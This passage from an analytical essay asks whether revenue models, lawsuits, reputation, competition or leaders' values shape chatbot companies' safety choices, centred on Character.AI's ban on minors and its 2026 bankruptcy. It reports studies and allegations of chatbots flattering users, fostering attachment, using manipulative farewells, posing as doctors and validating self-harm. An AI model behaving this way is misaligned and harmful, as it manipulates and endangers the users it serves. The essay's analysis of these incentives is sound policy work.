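This order of events fits the liability explanation well. One lawsuit led to a filter, and a year of lawsuits and investigations led to a much more costly restriction. The revenue argument fits them less well. Character.AI started showing ads in mid-2025, which gave it a new reason to want a large audience, but within months it turned part of that audience away.

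But liability is hard to separate from reputation, because every lawsuit was also a news story. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, presented the restriction as a matter of principle and told CNBC he hoped it "raises the bar for everybody else". He may have meant it, but principle alone doesn't explain why the company waited a year after the Setzer lawsuit.

The Kentucky Attorney General pointed out that the restriction still let minors use other features, including one called Stories. In October 2026, a coalition of attorneys general told a court that minors could get around the restriction and that the company or any buyer could reverse it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

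### What the restriction cost

By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts in the US, and nearly a tenth of them (more than 2.1 million) had a declared age under 18. The true share of minors was probably higher, because children can enter a false birthdate.

The company lost far more than a tenth of its users. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports 20 million a month before the restriction, but the company's new chief executive, Colin Adams, gave a figure of about 12 million in a sworn declaration filed in October 2026. The restriction can't explain the whole 40% fall unless many of the supposed adults were children. Some users may have disliked the ads or the cheaper AI models the company adopted, and others may have moved to rival apps. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo,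 2026) notes that the declaration doesn't give a date for the 12 million figure.

Total use seems to have fallen much less than the number of users. Average time per user rose from 80 minutes a day to about 120. If the two averages are comparable, total use fell by 10%, from 1.6 billion minutes a day to 1.44 billion. Character.AI may have lost many light users while keeping adults who used it heavily. This fits the liability explanation, since the best-known lawsuits concerned children, but the company would still have many users who might be dependent on its characters.

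The company's monthly ad revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million that August, for a total of $5.3 million, the most the company had ever earned in a month. It might have earned more if minors could still chat, but the restriction didn't stop its income from growing.

Turning minors away may even have saved Character.AI money. The company had 20 million users and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it earned at most 27 cents per user each month. It spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, or 50 cents per user, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Losing two million average users would reduce monthly revenue by up to $530,000 and computing costs by up to $1 million. If only half the computing bill came from answering users, the savings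 would be about $500,000, roughly equal to the lost revenue.

Character.AI's restriction on teenagers is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. The company gave up some usage, which mattered to investors who were paying for growth, but it may have given up little or no profit. A company that made money on every teenager would have had a stronger reason to resist such a restriction.

### When a company has little left to lose

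Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the company said the business was unsustainable even without them.

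Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, a year before the restriction on children, and its subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, so it would be wrong to conclude that protecting children ruined the company. The lawsuits may have done more damage than the legal bills alone, because they also discouraged the investors Character.AI needed to cover its losses.

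The bankruptcy also shows a limit to liability. In December, Character.AI announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a license and some other assets. Someone who sued a company worth $52 million and won $200 million could collect only about a quarter of the award, unless insurance or another defendant paid the rest. The owners of a startup near failure therefore have less to fear from a large verdict than Google's owners do. Liability should make rich companies more careful than poor ones, even if both earn money in the same way.

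According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), minors' accounts will not pass to the new owner. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. A sale would put new leaders in charge of the same app, which could provide a small test of the values explanation. If the new owner kept the ads and subscriptions but let minors chat freely again, the revenue model would not explain the change, though the new owner's finances might.

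### Reputation

OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, days after users began mocking it. This is better evidence that concern for reputation affects safety decisions than anything Character.AI did. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, since a person who gets excessive praise for a silly business idea has little to sue over.

Protecting a company's reputation doesn't always make its product safer, because customers may want something that critics consider harmful. The backlash against GPT-5 led OpenAI to partly restore its warmer predecessor within 24 hours, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025). OpenAI was protecting its reputation with users, but restoring the older model didn't make ChatGPT safer.

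Little-known companies have less reputation to protect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed the developers of several small companion apps. One said that a developer who cared only about money would "drop all guardrails", but also that stronger age checks would only drive users away. Another, Luong, said the incentive was to "just maximise engagement".

The app AICHIKI raised its minimum age from 13 to 16 before its developer spoke to the Bureau. After the interview, it also began requiring characters to be presented as 16 or older, possibly in response to journalists' attention. Neither change would cost an app much if its users only have to declare their age, because a 14-year-old can claim to be 16. Publicity may therefore produce cheap improvements more often than expensive ones.

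### Competition for users and investors

Competition can weaken safety whatever a company's revenue model. The clearest example is from October 2025, when OpenAI, under pressure from rivals, pushed for more daily users. ChatGPT did not yet have ads. A company funded by ads could have faced the same pressure if its users were leaving.

Rivals also make it harder for one company's restriction to protect anyone. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Character.AI earned at most $16 million in any quarter. A teenager who could no longer use it had many other apps to choose from, including Talkie, which stayed in Apple's store for another year.

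A company can argue that if it turns children away, they will only move to a worse app, so it would lose users without making anyone safer. This is partly right, but some children won't bother to look for another app. The argument also favors a rule that applies to every company, so a company that makes this argument while lobbying against such a rule is probably protecting its income.

Competition for investors can make a company more or less cautious about safety, depending on whether investors worry more about slow growth or a scandal. Investors wanted growth from OpenAI, but their alarm over the Grok scandal was also one of the reported reasons the company shelved erotica in March 2026.

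### Leaders' values

The best evidence that values matter would be a company that gave up substantial income before anyone threatened it. Clear examples from 2026 are hard to find. OpenAI's decision to give up erotica comes closest, because customers wanted the product and no court had ordered the company to drop it. But investors' worries and technical problems also played a part, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over suicides. Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads is also voluntary, but it costs the company little.

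Company values may matter even though there is no clean example of their effect. When leaders refuse from the start to build a harmful feature, outsiders can't measure the revenue the company gave up. Such refusals are also less likely to make the news than a decision to withdraw a feature after a scandal.

Values may matter most where the law and the revenue model leave a company free to choose. xAI promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, but its rivals also had paying customers, some of whom would presumably have paid for sexualized images like Grok's.

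Values can also affect which revenue model a company chooses. A founder who worries about manipulation may choose subscriptions over ads and also train the chatbot not to pressure users to keep talking. Researchers who compared that company with an ad-funded rival might credit subscriptions for its less manipulative replies, even though the founder's values led to both. The best way to separate the two effects is to study companies that change either their revenue model or their leaders, but not both.

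### Whether test scores follow revenue models

If revenue models were the main influence on manipulation, tests of many chatbots should show it. *DarkBench*, by Kran and colleagues (2025), was an early attempt to measure manipulation across providers. It used 660 prompts to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for six kinds of behavior, including flattery, favoring the developer's own products, and encouraging users to form an attachment to the chatbot. Meta's Llama 3 70B encouraged attachment most often, in 97% of tests, while Anthropic's models had the lowest overall rates of manipulative behavior.

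The result seems to be weak evidence for the revenue argument, even though Meta earns most of its money from ads and Anthropic shows none. Anyone could download and run Llama 3, and Meta earned no ad revenue when they did. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and the researchers tested the models rather than the apps in which most people use them.

Results from the newer tests described earlier don't consistently match revenue models either. In the 2026 experiment with sponsored flights, Claude was among the most protective models, and its maker has the least to do with advertising, which fits the revenue explanation. But Google earns far more from ads than Grok's maker does, and its model recommended the expensive flight less than half as often as Grok did. In the test of sycophancy, models from companies with very different sources of income all tended to flatter users.

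The farewell study includes too few companies to show whether ads matter. The three companion apps with ads averaged 43% manipulative farewells, more than the two that only sold add-ons. Of the ten ways to choose three of these five apps, three give an average of 43% or more. If ads had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction three times in ten. Even if the three apps with ads had been the three worst, the probability of that result by chance would be one in ten.

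Testing more models from the same companies doesn't provide independent cases, because a company's models share its staff, training methods and lawyers. Small companion apps could provide them, especially if researchers compared apps built on the same underlying AI model. These apps also face little legal or public pressure, so their revenue models may have more influence on their behavior than a large company's would.

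### Lawsuits against other companies

Companies with different revenue models have been sued over their chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his thoughts of self-harm before his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29. By November it faced five wrongful death lawsuits, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. In March 2026, Google faced a lawsuit alleging that Gemini had driven a man to suicide.

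OpenAI responded to its lawsuit within weeks, as Character.AI had, but it let teenagers keep chatting. One likely reason is that teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork as well as companionship, so removing them would have done more harm to users and to OpenAI's prospects. Both companies sold subscriptions, so the difference probably has more to do with the product than with the revenue model.

States have sued too, mostly over what companies told the public or what their chatbots claimed to be. Pennsylvania's medical board took action against Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had misled people about ChatGPT's medical expertise. Kentucky's January lawsuit against Character.AI is more relevant to the revenue argument, because the state accuses the company of using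 addictive design to hook minors.

These are allegations, and a company may settle or lose for reasons unrelated to how it earns money. But even an unproven claim changes how a company weighs the cost of a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $6 million a year and the company fears a $50 million verdict. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that verdict by 12 percentage points, before counting legal fees and bad publicity.

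### Laws on what chatbots do

In 2025, New York passed the first state law specifically on chatbots. It requires providers of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm. California followed with SB 243, which requires a protocol to keep companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and bars sexually explicit material for users known to be minors. Every three hours, providers must also remind these minors that the chatbot isn't human and suggest that they take a break.

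Legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and by the end of July governors had signed 16. Many bills copied parts of SB 243. Most proposals would require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, refer people in crisis to help, and avoid posing as a licensed professional. Ten of the 16 laws have specific provisions for minors. JCOTS suggests that legislators focused on minors partly because a White House order discouraged strict state laws on AI but made an exception for child safety.

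Most of these rules leave the revenue model alone. If a chatbot has to mention a suicide hotline, its provider can still earn more by making people attached to it. The rules differ in how directly they affect that incentive:

| What the rule restricts | Example | Effect on the provider's income |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | SB 243's ban on sexual material for known minors | Small, unless people pay for those replies |
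| Time spent | A break reminder every three hours | Small, since users can ignore it |
| Access | The proposed federal GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions | Loss of all income from minors |
| Rewards | Limits on unpredictable rewards for minors in some state bills | Loss of one way to increase use or spending |
| Revenue | The federal KIDS Act's proposed ban on using minors' data for targeted ads | Less income from each minor |

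A break reminder every three hours would do little even for heavy users. Someone who used Character.AI for two hours straight, its average daily use, would never see one. JCOTS recommends a reminder every two hours, for adults as well as minors, and a ban on designs that make it harder to leave a chat than to stay.

The laws' scope is also a problem. JCOTS argues that regulating "AI companions" separately makes little sense because people also turn to general chatbots for companionship. A law that covers only apps sold as companions could miss ChatGPT, and the long lists of exemptions in some laws might exempt other large providers. Phrases such as "reasonable efforts" let a company decide how much to spend until a court or regulator tells it otherwise.

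Penalties can outweigh a weak revenue incentive. One Virginia bill would have allowed fines of up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A violation lasting 30 days could have cost a company $1.5 million, more than a quarter of what Character.AI earned in its best month. But attorneys general have small staffs and many other cases, so a company may reasonably expect to escape a fine, as game companies did when they ignored loot box rules.

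### Rules on rewards and revenue

The version of SB 243 introduced in January 2025 would have required providers to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill.

It is not clear why the rule on rewards was removed. JCOTS reports that the bill changed substantially at the request of industry representatives and that many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. The changes it mentions are exemptions for smart speakers and video games, so they don't show that companies asked for the rule's removal. If they did, that would fit the pattern in the games industry, which fights hardest against rules that threaten its income.

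The rule was also open to a reasonable objection, because every chatbot reply is somewhat unpredictable and a court would have had to decide when a good one counted as a reward. The rule would have been much easier to apply to a random card draw or a daily coin bonus. Limits on unpredictable rewards for minors have since reappeared in other states' proposals.

Rules on revenue avoid some of this difficulty, because investigators can more easily check whether a company sold targeted ads to minors than whether its chatbot made them dependent. The KIDS Act, which would ban the use of minors' data for such ads, had passed the House of Representatives by August 2026, but no federal chatbot bill had become law. A competing proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers, which include break reminders and crisis referrals for minors.

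In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report their revenue by age group and the safety measures they had rejected. Some of these companies earned most of their money from ads, while OpenAI's consumer income came from subscriptions. FTC staff can therefore check whether the ad-funded companies rejected different measures, and whether the reasons they gave were financial. The orders impose no new safety rules, but they could help lawmakers decide which kind of rule is needed.
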